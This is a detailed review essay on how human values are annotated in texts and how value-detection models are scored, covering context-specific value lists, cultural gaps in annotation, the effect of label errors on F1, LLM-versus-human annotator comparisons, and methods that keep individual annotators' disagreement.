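Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by giving up on a universal list of values. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) defines a context-specific value as one that is "applicable and defined specifically within a context". On social media, for example, privacy matters and can mean control over how others collect and share one's information, while physical health is probably irrelevant.

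Their method, Axies, starts from a collection of opinions about one topic. It has two main stages:

1. **Exploration.** Each annotator reads opinions alone and notes the values behind them, with a name and keywords for each. A program that uses a language model to measure similarity always shows the opinion that is least like anything the group has already read or the annotator has already noted. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row have not changed their lists.
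2. **Consolidation.** The annotators combine their lists. The program presents the two most similar values first, and the group merges them, rewords them or keeps both. The group then writes a defining goal for each value and checks the list against Schwartz's account of what values are, leaving out the requirement that they transcend contexts.

Liscio and colleagues tried this on 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions in the Netherlands and 3,221 about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Two groups of three researchers each produced one list of values for each topic, and the lists contained between 9 and 14 values. Exploration took a little over an hour per person, and consolidation took about two hours per group.

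One Covid-19 opinion favours allowing visitors into nursing homes because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." An opponent would probably argue that visitors bring in the virus. Kiesel and colleagues' taxonomy could label both arguments "have good health". One of the Axies lists has separate entries for mental health and for safety and health, so a policymaker can see what the two sides disagree about.

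To evaluate the lists, two graduate students with a background in policy rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the Covid-19 values much higher for Covid-19 policy than for energy policy, and the energy values much higher for energy policy. Fifty-two crowdworkers found most of the values clear, with average ratings of 4.41 out of 5 for Covid-19 and 4.11 for energy. The exception was "distrust", which the list explained as the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

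The evidence that different groups produce consistent lists is weaker. Crowdworkers labelled the same 100 opinions per topic with both groups' lists, and every value in one list shared at least one opinion with some value in the other. This test is easy to pass, because two values that each apply to 20 opinions need to share only one, even if just one of the values applies to each of the other 38. Some pairs clearly matched, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". But one group's "fairness" was split between "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" in the other's list, and entries such as "feasibility" and "inevitability" hardly look like values.

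A follow-up study, *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022), found the same lists more specific to their contexts than Schwartz's and more suitable for annotation. It suggests that laypeople will find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that their choice will be more informative to policymakers. That seems right for a decision about wind turbines, but general values are better for studying broad tendencies, such as openness to immigration.

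Designers of technology had already faced the same problem. Value sensitive design aims to build technology around the values of the people it affects, but a team that starts with its own list of values may miss what those people care about. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) warned of "the pitfalls of classification" and used three case studies to show how designers could draw out local expressions of values instead. Pommeranz and colleagues argued that designers need to translate abstract values into specific contexts, and that most people need prompts to reflect on values because it does not come naturally. Liscio and colleagues build on this work, and the opinions in Axies serve as such prompts. Arzberger, Lagos Rojas and Colombo similarly use AI-generated images to explore how individuals understand a value in light of their identities and experiences.

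Researchers who use local lists lose the ability to compare values across debates. "Landscape preservation" has no counterpart in the Covid-19 lists, so nobody can use it to ask whether Dutch citizens care more about nature in one debate than in the other. Researchers could link each local value to a general one, but landscape preservation might belong under care for nature, tradition or even security, if people fear losing the place they know. Whoever links them makes this choice once for every text, as Kiesel and colleagues did when they placed "have no debts" under personal security.

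Researchers could publish both the local label that annotators chose and the general value to which the researchers assigned it. Readers could then at least see the link between the two and change it. A local council could use the local labels, and a cross-national study could use the general values.

### American readers of Chinese posts and Islamic sayings

The argument datasets use one list of values for texts from very different settings. Kiesel and colleagues translated the Chinese arguments from Zhihu by machine and corrected the English by hand. For their annotators in the United States, they explained unfamiliar terms such as the "996 overtime system", in which employees work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. An American can learn from such a note what the system is, but not what it brings to mind for someone who has worked under it.

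The arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, whose texts are attributed to the early Islamic leader Ali ibn Abi Talib, changed more before they reached the annotators. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues worked from Farsi translations of the Arabic. They copied some premises word for word and distilled others from longer passages, wrote the conclusions themselves, and rephrased a few statements to oppose those conclusions. They then machine-translated the arguments into English, and native Farsi speakers reviewed the translations.

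One of these arguments is against giving to the poor in secret, because giving openly shows others how to help and so spreads the practice. Its labels are caring and concern for others. A Muslim reader might also see religious faith in it, since whether to give openly or secretly is an old question in Islamic teaching. Both research teams acknowledge the risk of such cultural gaps, and Kiesel and colleagues think annotators from different cultures are needed to detect the resulting bias.

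The published frequencies give some idea of whether the annotators missed a lot. Adding them up gives the average number of the 54 values that each argument received:

| Source | Values per argument |
|---|---|
| Short arguments by crowdworkers | 4.2 |
| Zhihu | 2.7 |
| *The New York Times* | 1.6 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 1.5 |

The low count of values in the Islamic texts is poor evidence that a cultural gap caused American annotators to overlook most of them. The *New York Times* editorials, which should have been familiar to these annotators, received almost as few value labels. The expert's review of disputed labels from both sources may also have removed many values that the workers' votes alone would have kept.

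The value labels on a collection of religious texts look suspicious. Annotators assigned "have a good reputation" to 11 percent of the arguments, "be holding religious faith" to only 10 percent, and "be respecting traditions" to none. These labels could still be right, because a saying about generosity can appeal to generosity alone. But readers who know the tradition might find faith in many more of the arguments. Until such readers label the same arguments, nobody can tell whether programs score low on this source because of their own mistakes or the annotators'.

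Researchers could also separate the effects of translation and culture. Bilingual readers in China could label the Zhihu arguments in Chinese and, some months later, in English, while Americans label the English version. If the Chinese readers' labels change with the language, the translation is probably responsible. If their labels stay the same but differ from the Americans', the difference more likely comes from background knowledge or outlook.

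Hiring local annotators would not fully solve the problem, because people within a country also connect different acts with the same value. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a method that could help. Participants receive a list of values specific to each question, then choose and rank values from it twice, first as they think their community would and then for themselves. Applied to arguments, this method would show whether a Chinese annotator who sees social stability in a post is reporting a common reading or a personal one.

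### Similar passages in different languages

Scharfbillig and colleagues looked for similar passages that their language teams had labelled differently. They translated the highlighted passages into English and grouped those that shared at least half their words. When a group contained different value labels, the team leaders considered whether each label suited its linguistic and cultural context.

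Their published example shows how hard it is to find comparable passages this way. A Greek passage about President Erdoğan's closeness to Vladimir Putin is labelled "power: dominance". A German passage in the same group, about a wish to bring Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky together, is labelled "universalism: tolerance". The two passages mention some of the same people but make different points, so their labels should differ. The group even includes a Dutch passage, labelled as tradition, about a politician's uncle and cousin in the Flemish Green party.

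Matching passages by shared words can also miss the most informative comparisons. "We must cut carbon emissions" and "Our country should release less greenhouse gas" make similar claims with almost no words in common, so a difference between their labels would be far more informative. Scharfbillig and colleagues do not report how many groups they flagged or how often the team leaders found a real difference in interpretation.

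The language teams labelled some values at different rates. Self-direction, for instance, was more common in the Turkish texts than in the Greek ones. But each team read its own country's news and manifestos, so the difference may lie in the texts, the annotators or both. During training, every annotator labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, which would allow a more direct comparison. If the labels they gave it before discussing them differed more between language teams than within them, differences in the texts could not be the reason.

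## What can a model's score against these labels show?

To test a program that detects values, researchers run it on texts it has not seen and compare its output with the reference labels. A low score can mean that the program detects values poorly, that the labels are wrong, or that the labels follow a convention the program had no chance to learn.

### The ceiling that wrong labels set

Most studies in this field report F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's yeses that match a reference label) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the program finds). The harmonic mean of the two simplifies to:

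F1 = 2 × matching yeses / (program's yeses + reference yeses)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 arguments truly appeal to loyalty. The reference labels correctly mark 40 of them, miss ten and wrongly mark 19 others, for a total of 59. A perfect program would mark exactly the 50 true appeals. Scored against the labels, its precision would be 40/50, or 0.80, its recall 40/59, or 0.68, and its F1 80/109, or 0.73. The perfect program falls more than a quarter short of the maximum F1, even though the labels are correct for about 97 percent of the arguments. The shortfall is this large because few of the arguments appeal to loyalty. If 500 did, and the labels again missed ten and wrongly marked 19, the perfect program's F1 would be 0.97.

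The formula treats the program and the labels alike, so the labels would also score 0.73 against the truth. To calculate the ceiling for a real dataset, researchers would need to know which arguments truly appeal to loyalty, and with that knowledge they could score programs against the truth directly.

Agreement between annotators only roughly indicates the ceiling on a model's score. At the level of agreement in the 2022 dataset, a second worker agrees with about 53 percent of a first worker's yes labels, so one worker scored against another would get an F1 of about 0.53. Labels merged from three workers are probably better, but how much better depends on whether the workers' mistakes are independent. If all three misread an argument in the same way, agreement rises but the ceiling falls. The ceiling also depends on what counts as the truth. The austerity argument's label "have a stable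 society" is correct if labels should capture what a speaker might say in the argument's defence, but not if they should capture what the argument depends on.

A program can also score above the ceiling by copying the annotators' habits. Perhaps the 19 wrongly labelled arguments all praise teamwork, and the annotators tend to mark loyalty as present when they see the word "teamwork". A program trained on thousands of their other labels can learn the same habit.

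| Program | Correct yeses | Wrong yeses | F1 against the truth | F1 against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Copies the annotators exactly | 40 | 19 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Permissive | 50 | 40 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The copying program scores higher against these labels than the perfect one. The permissive program also scores slightly higher than the cautious one, although the cautious one is better and neither copies anyone. For these two rows, the labels' errors fall at random, so the cautious program's 30 yeses match 24 labels on average and the permissive program's 90 yeses match about 41. The order changes because the labels contain too many yeses, so a program can score higher by saying yes more often. With ten wrongly added yeses instead of 19, the cautious program would still score higher, at 0.60 to 0.58.

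Accuracy is safer than F1 for comparing models when some labels are wrong. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, regardless of the argument or the models' own mistakes, the more accurate model will still score higher on average. This isn't guaranteed for F1. On either measure, a model gains an unfair advantage if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. A lead of one or two hundredths is therefore weak evidence that one model identifies values better than another.

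### The scores from 2022 to 2026

Kiesel and colleagues' first classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.25 over the 54 values in 2022. The winning entry in the 2023 competition combined 12 language models and reached 0.56 over the 20 categories. Both scores are now only of historical interest, and the gap between them is weak evidence of progress, because finding 20 broad categories is easier than finding 54 narrow values. On the 2023 test arguments, a program that answers yes to everything gets 0.13 for the values and 0.26 for the categories. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on both tasks, and it scored 0.26 for the values and 0.42 for the categories.

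| Year | Texts and labels | Program | F1 | F1 of a trivial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Short arguments, 54 values | First classifiers | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2023 | Main test arguments, 20 categories | Winner | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 2023 | Nahj al-Balagha, 20 categories | Same winner | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | *The New York Times*, 20 categories | Same winner | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2024 | Sentences in nine languages, 19 values | Winner | 0.39 | 0.06 |
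| 2024 | The same sentences in English, 19 values | Best entry using English | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2026 | The same sentences in English, 19 values | Best trained model | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The trivial program answers yes to everything in the first four rows and guesses at random in the others.

The 2023 winner did much worse on the two sources missing from its training data, the Islamic texts and the newspaper editorials. Its recall barely changed, from 0.62 on the main test to 0.62 and 0.57, but its precision fell from 0.51 to 0.23 and 0.16. The program still found most of the labelled values, but it also added many that were not in the labels.

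Some of this drop would have happened even if the program had been just as good at recognizing values in the new texts. The average category applies to 15 percent of the main test arguments but only 7 percent of the Islamic ones. When a category is rarer, the same rate of false alarms produces more wrong labels for every correct one. If only the frequency of the categories had changed, the F1 for the Islamic texts would be about 0.41, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. That accounts for around two thirds of the fall from 0.56 to 0.34. For the editorials, the same calculation explains less than half of the fall. In both cases, the rest could come from the program recognizing values less accurately or from annotators overlooking them, which is quite possible for religious texts that Western annotators read in translation.

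The 2024 competition, ValueEval'24, used the sentences that experts had labelled for the Joint Research Centre. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine teams took part. The winning team's model processed the text in its original languages and took as input the two preceding sentences as well as the one it had to label. The organisers also ran the 2023 winner on the new data without retraining it. It scored 0.20, while a newly trained BERT scored 0.24. The year before, it had scored 0.56 to BERT's 0.42.

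The organisers conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across genres, and they suspect that news and manifestos express values differently from short arguments. But the labelling rules had changed along with the texts. The 2023 winner was trained on labels from crowdworkers who said yes to anything that might be a justification, which gave the average argument about three categories. For the new texts, experts looked for the dominant value, and their labels average 0.58 values per sentence. A model that followed the old convention would score badly under the new one even if it interpreted every sentence correctly.

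Differences in how the expert teams labelled may also have helped the multilingual entries. Experts assigned a value label to 86 percent of the Hebrew sentences but only 30 percent of the French ones. A model that sees the original language can learn to assign labels more often in Hebrew, whereas English translations partly hide which team did the labelling. Translation also loses meaning, and the winning model was unusually large, so the published scores do not show how much each factor mattered.

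By 2026, the best score on the English sentences had risen only slightly. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, reached 0.314 with a small language model trained on 44,758 labelled sentences. *Beyond Independent Labels* reports 0.294 for a simpler version. Both scores are below that of the 2024 multilingual winner, which was officially 0.39, or 0.36 if its 19 separate scores are averaged.

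Yeste and Rosso also gave three general-purpose language models the definitions of the values but no training examples, and the best model scored 0.241. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so these results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Other reasons for a low score

A small trained model can beat a general-purpose model several hundred times its size partly because it learns the annotators' conventions in training. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Qwen2.5-72B, which was not trained on these labels, assigned an average of 1.07 values to each sentence, nearly twice as many as the experts. Even if it had found every expert label, its F1 pooled over all answers could not have exceeded 0.70. Some of its extra labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been secondary values that the experts saw and left out because of their rule.

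An experiment by Yeste and Rosso shows that a model's score can rise without the model getting better at reading individual sentences. They wrote 58 short notes defining the values and explaining how to tell neighbouring values apart, then gave each model the two notes most relevant to each sentence. When the small trained model also received the surrounding document, the notes raised its score from 0.285 to 0.314. When they trained it with two randomly chosen notes instead, it still reached 0.311. Yeste and Rosso conclude that this model gained from repeated exposure to the definitions rather than from the relevance of the notes to each sentence. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model they tested in the same way, reliably gained only from relevant notes.

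Missing context can also lower a score. The experts labelled sentences as part of whole articles and manifestos, but most of the 2024 teams gave their programs one sentence at a time. In Yeste and Rosso's study, supplying the rest of the document raised the small model's score from 0.260 to 0.285. One test sentence reports a minister's argument that maintaining living standards requires immigration. The model chose benevolence when it was given only the sentence, but chose societal security, the reference label, when it was also given the document and two notes about security. A person who saw only the sentence might well have chosen benevolence too.

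Some values are rare. Humility is labelled in about one in 400 sentences, which leaves roughly 35 examples in the test set. The 2024 winner scored 0 on humility and 0.63 on care for nature, yet both count equally towards the average. Humility is so rare that a model has little chance to learn it, and a few wrong labels among the 35 test examples would noticeably change the model's score on it.

A model's score also depends on the cut-off researchers choose. Trained models produce a probability for each value, and the cut-off is how high that probability must be to count as a yes. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well a model could recognise a social or a personal focus in a sentence. Adjusting the cut-offs and adding information from word lists raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.57. Adjusting the cut-offs alone raised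 it only to 0.43, and for another pair of broad categories lowered F1 from 0.42 to 0.38.

The models may still be weak at the task. Errors in the labels would have to be enormous to fully explain a score of 0.31, so plain misreading could account for much of the shortfall. To estimate how much label errors lower the score, researchers could take sentences on which the model and the reference label differ and show both answers to new experts without revealing which is which. The score would reflect real weakness if the experts nearly always preferred the reference label, but many of the counted errors would be defensible readings if they had no preference.

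### Do models label better than people?

Some studies report that models match or beat human annotators. Epstein and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on average ratings, and its mean error against the crowd's average was 0.763 points, compared with 1.113 for individual raters.

The comparison favours the model because it was trained to predict averages, while the raters gave their own readings. Suppose six people rate a post, and each rating is a shared reading of the post plus a personal deviation. Averaging cancels most of the deviations, but an individual's rating still includes their own. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a program that predicted the shared reading exactly would have only about 37 percent of an individual's error, or roughly 0.4 points here. The tuned model predicted the average rating better than a typical person did, but its error was still well above 0.4 points.

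This calculation is rough because the real ratings cluster at zero. For personal security, which raters seldom saw in a post, the model's error was 0.395 and the individuals' was 0.414. Because of the clustering, a program that always answered zero might do about as well, so it would be a useful additional baseline.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tried to make the comparison fairer by not treating a majority vote as the truth. They used more than 250,000 human annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, labelled for the five moral foundations. Their version of Dawid and Skene's statistical method weakly assumes at the start that annotators are right more often than wrong, and it lets a disputed text keep an uncertain label. They added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and ranked it among the people.

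Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ranked in the top quarter by balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of present foundations that an annotator finds and the share of absent ones that they leave out.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations missed | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| False alarms | 16.1% | 10.1% |

At these rates, the share of flagged texts that are correct depends on how common a foundation is. If 80 of 1,000 texts appeal to loyalty, a typical model would flag about 213 texts, 64 of them correctly. A typical person would flag about 131, 38 of them correctly. Roughly 30 percent of the flags would be correct in both cases, but the model would find many more of the appeals to loyalty.

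All of these results depend on an estimated truth that each model's own votes helped to produce. This matters most for the news passages, which have only 1.33 human annotations each on average. At least two thirds of them had a single human reader, so the model supplied half of the votes on those passages. Leaving the model's votes out when estimating the truth would remove this advantage. A model at the 100th percentile on the Reddit comments had outscored only six people, because no one else annotated them. When the question was whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom.

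The method also assumes that each text has one true answer. If people say "yes" only to clear appeals and the models also include faint ones, the method must count one of these habits as error. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to check posts in which a model had found substantially more than the annotators, and the expert usually sided with the model. But checking such posts cannot show what the models missed.

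Claude also seems to have overread one of the published examples, an angry comment about a therapist who told a friend something in confidence. It found all five foundations in the comment, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues compare a model's answers with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a merged label. They separate opinions from slips by first estimating how often people contradict themselves when they label the same item again.

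Suppose three of five readers see humility in a post and two do not. A model that says yes is right by majority vote but agrees with only 60 percent of the readers. If one of the two who said no made a mistake and would correct it on a second look, agreement rises to 80 percent. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot agree with all five readers as long as any real disagreement remains.

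When Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a program that detects toxic comments, its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This score is the probability that the program rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Scores for value detectors would probably fall a lot too, because their annotators often disagree. To find out, researchers would need the individual votes and some repeated labels from the same people. The method also treats an annotator's consistent misunderstanding as a valid opinion, so it is better suited to studying how readers differ than to testing whether a program can apply Schwartz's definitions.

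### When language models supply the answer key

Comparing models with people is even harder if language models helped choose the reference labels. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 language models on their 1,000 Russian texts, and their main analysis covered the 20 that reliably gave usable answers. Each model ranked the three of Schwartz's ten values that best fitted a text. On average, the models' first choice matched the reference label for 68 percent of texts, and one of their three choices matched it for 89 percent. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked the reference value first for 86 percent of texts.

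The reference labels came from two other language models, and the test kept only the texts on which those two agreed, about a third of those both had labelled. This probably made the test easier, and it favours any model that labels texts as those two do. Gemma appears to have matched the reference labels more often than the human annotators, who individually matched them 78 percent of the time. The two annotators both confirmed the reference label for only 61 percent of the texts.

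The published averages imply that, on the 50 texts for which neither person chose the reference label, the 20 models still ranked that label first about half of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among ten values. Perhaps both people were wrong about many of these texts. It seems at least as likely that language models interpret texts in similar ways, and that a score against labels from other language models partly measures this similarity.

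About 51 percent of the models' wrong first choices were neighbours of the reference value on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24 percent that Chetvergov and colleagues would expect from each model's general preference for certain labels. In two thirds of the wrong answers, the reference value was the model's second or third choice. We would expect both results if many texts express two related values and the single-label task counts one of them as wrong.

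Some errors run mostly in one direction, which ambiguity alone does not explain. The models labelled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts as universalism. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it listed the value names without definitions, while the human annotators had a guide. In everyday language, benevolence includes kindness to strangers, which Schwartz counts as universalism. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning would make this error even if it interpreted the text correctly. Repeating the test with definitions in the prompt would show how much of the error comes from leaving them out.

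The order of the models hardly changed when Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the 611 texts on which both people had confirmed the reference label (a rank correlation of 0.994). Doubtful labels therefore had little effect on the ranking of these models, whose abilities differed widely. Two models with nearly equal scores could still switch order, and the confirmed texts had passed through the same selection by two language models as the other texts.

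### The same verdict on different grounds

High agreement can also hide differences in how people and models reach their answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short moral scenarios from the ETHICS test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the scenarios. For three of the test's five parts, people and models also chose the moral grounds for their verdicts from a fixed list.

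In one scenario, a driver's excuse for not paying a toll in cash is that the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models chose "morally wrong." The same difference appeared across the part of the test about duties and excuses. The people's most common reason was "irrelevant," at 38 percent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. Promise-keeping also appeared much less often in the models' answers than in the people's.

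The models' verdicts were less close to human ones than 88 or 89 percent suggests. Pairs of annotators also agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but the figures are not directly comparable because the models were compared with the majority verdict. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, 88 percent agreement between pairs means that an annotator sides with the majority about 94 percent of the time on average. That figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helps to form the majority.

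People also differed from one another in the grounds they gave. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of chosen principles on a scale from 0 (no principle in common) to 1 (identical sets). For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For duties, it was 0.27 and 0.24. So the models were only slightly further from people than people were from each other. The models' consistent shift towards certain grounds is better evidence of a real difference, because random variation would not produce it. This evidence concerns the reasons that models state, and Machidon and colleagues point out that these may not have caused the verdicts.

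Value labels are less prone to this problem than moral verdicts, because a value label names a reason. A program that labels the library speech as tradition has identified the councillor's reason, which predicting whether people want to keep the library open doesn't require. But a program can also reach the right label by a shortcut, such as treating great age as a sign of tradition. Researchers can test for this by pairing the library speech with the argument for replacing old wiring, where the shortcut fails. An average F1 over thousands of ordinary texts may not reveal the shortcut, because it works on most of them.

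### Can an ethics test have a ground truth?

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue that no benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs correct answers. People can check whether a photograph shows a cat, but for a moral dilemma, the test's designers usually have only the verdicts of the people they asked. A system that matches those verdicts has predicted what some people think is right, but whether those people are right is still in dispute. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this makes it natural to ask whose values a system follows.

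A majority verdict does not become a moral fact by serving as an answer key. Machidon and colleagues accept this about their own data and treat the majority label as a point of comparison. The claim that a benchmark of moral correctness is impossible is harder to defend. A moral realist can reply that moral questions have correct answers even if people find them hard to establish, and that some answers are hardly in doubt, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. A test of such cases could at least identify a system that gets them wrong. It would show little about how a system handles disputed cases, where people would most want guidance.

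The argument is much weaker against labels that only describe which values someone appeals to. Whether the union leader appealed to loyalty does not depend on what loyalty is worth, so a test of value detection can have correct answers even if ethical questions have none, as long as the test's questions are precise. The questions in many existing datasets are not precise, but better instructions can fix this without settling any dispute in moral philosophy.

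Some value labels fall in between, such as Zhao and colleagues' ratings of how far a news item supports justice. A model's score against those labels shows how well it predicts the ratings that eight people gave using a scoring guide, and LaCroix and Luccioni's question about whose values a system follows still fully applies.

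## What could replace a single correct label?

Researchers can keep the annotators' individual votes instead of merging them. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues call this approach data perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). They want datasets to preserve annotators' perspectives, in medical decision making as well as in more obviously subjective tasks.

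*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) proposed "crowd truth", in which many people's answers about the same sentence show the range of reasonable interpretations. It also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and is closest to agreement. Researchers can keep every annotator's label without accepting that claim. Whether a union leader's speech appealed to loyalty does not depend on how many annotators noticed, but that number is still useful to someone who wants to know how listeners will take the speech.

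A more cautious version comes from Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, which sets label variation apart from label error. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Some methods resolve variation, by merging votes or discarding disputed texts, while others try to learn from it. The main ways of learning from it differ in what researchers keep and what they ask a program to predict:

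| Option | What researchers store | What the program predicts | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | The share of annotators who gave each answer | That share | The gap between the predicted and actual shares |
| Annotator model | Who gave which answer | Each person's answer | How often the prediction matches that person |
| Jury | Who gave which answer, and facts about each person | The answers of a chosen panel | How closely the predictions match the panel members' own answers |
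| Dispute flag | Whether the annotators differed | Whether they will differ | How many disputes the program finds, and how many of its flags are right |

### Scoring a predicted share

Suppose three of five annotators see humility in the post about invisible disabilities, so the soft label for yes is 0.6. A program usually learns such shares by minimising cross-entropy. If *p* is the actual share of yeses and *q* the predicted share, then:

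cross-entropy = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

One measure is low when the program gives a high probability to the answers people chose. Manhattan distance is simpler and adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of each answer.

| Actual share of yeses | Predicted share | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.6 |
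| 100% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.2 |

Cross-entropy gives the perfect prediction in the first row a much worse score than the imperfect one in the last row, because it includes the annotators' own disagreement. This does no harm in training, since predicting the actual share still gives the best possible score for each post. But it makes scores hard to interpret, since a program can score badly merely because people disagree. A single overconfident prediction can also dominate the average, because the penalty is infinite if a program rules out an answer that even one annotator chose. Manhattan distance, by contrast, is always 0 for a perfect prediction and never exceeds 2.

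On a rating scale, Manhattan distance also ignores how far apart the ratings are. If every rater gives a post 1 out of 6 for humility, predicting that they all give it 2 is as bad as predicting that they all give it 6. Wasserstein distance measures how far the ratings would have to move, so the two predictions get distances of 1 and 5.

### The 2025 shared task

The third Learning With Disagreements competition used both distances (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and natural language inference. Teams could predict the shares, the individual annotators' answers or both. None of the datasets concerns values, but irony and sarcasm also require readers to infer what a writer left unsaid.

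The irony dataset has 18,778 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages, with about five annotators per pair. The best team's average Manhattan distance was 0.42, so its predicted share of yeses was off by about 21 percentage points. A baseline that predicted the same typical distribution for every reply was off by 26 points. The improvement looks small partly because five votes are a noisy target. If 30 percent of all readers would call a reply ironic, even a program that predicts exactly 30 percent will miss the share among five annotators by 17 points on average.

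Predicting individual annotators' answers was even harder. The best program got 28.9 percent of the irony answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most common answer, and no other team significantly beat that simple rule. On the inference data, which had only four annotators, the best error rate was 0.12 against 0.35. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the irony task was difficult because it had so many annotators (506). The leading programs on the inference data also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which few value datasets include.

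The three teams that best predicted shares first predicted each individual's answer and then counted the predicted votes. The overall winner put an annotator's earlier answers into a language model's prompt, which helped a great deal, while adding the person's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team trained a smaller model, which did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show how well any of these programs would predict new annotators' answers.

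The inference data came from a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which annotators later reviewed their labels and withdrew some of them. The competition used the labels from before that review, so a program could get a perfect score only by predicting the annotators' mistakes as well as their considered opinions.

### One output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, avoided the inconsistencies of merged labels by training a model on each annotator's own labels. One part of the model, trained on everyone's labels, converts a text into numbers, and a separate output for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label. If a user needs one answer, the model takes a majority vote among these predictions.

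They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Its F1 score against the majority label was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models scored 0.535 and took seven times as long to train. Some of the improvement may come from labelling fewer posts as hateful. The model trained on majority labels found more of the hateful posts but also wrongly flagged more posts, so a stricter cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

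The method did less well on emotions in Reddit posts, where it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Six of the 82 annotators had supplied fewer than 100 training labels, and very few of the labels for any one emotion were positive, so some outputs had no positive examples to learn from. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 least active annotators, the method beat the ordinary model on four emotions, though most of the differences were small. Rare values would cause the same problem. Pooling similar annotators, as *Beyond Majority Voting* does, would help only if some of them had come across the value in the texts they labelled.

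The predicted votes are more clearly useful as a warning that the program's final answer may be wrong. Their variance matched the real disagreement better than an ordinary model's confidence did. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the final answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. The maximum is 0.25. A website could send the posts with the highest variance to a human moderator.

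### Choosing the jury

A soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. If 40 percent of annotators call a comment toxic, it may matter whether they are the people it attacks. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the user of a program decide whose opinions count.

The program uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters also reported characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The program predicts each rater's score for a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many such juries from the raters, averages the predicted scores within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

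Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's mix of raters would have supplied. These juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. The program predicted the chosen jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that gives one answer for everybody. The composition of the jury therefore matters, but the experiment had no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better.

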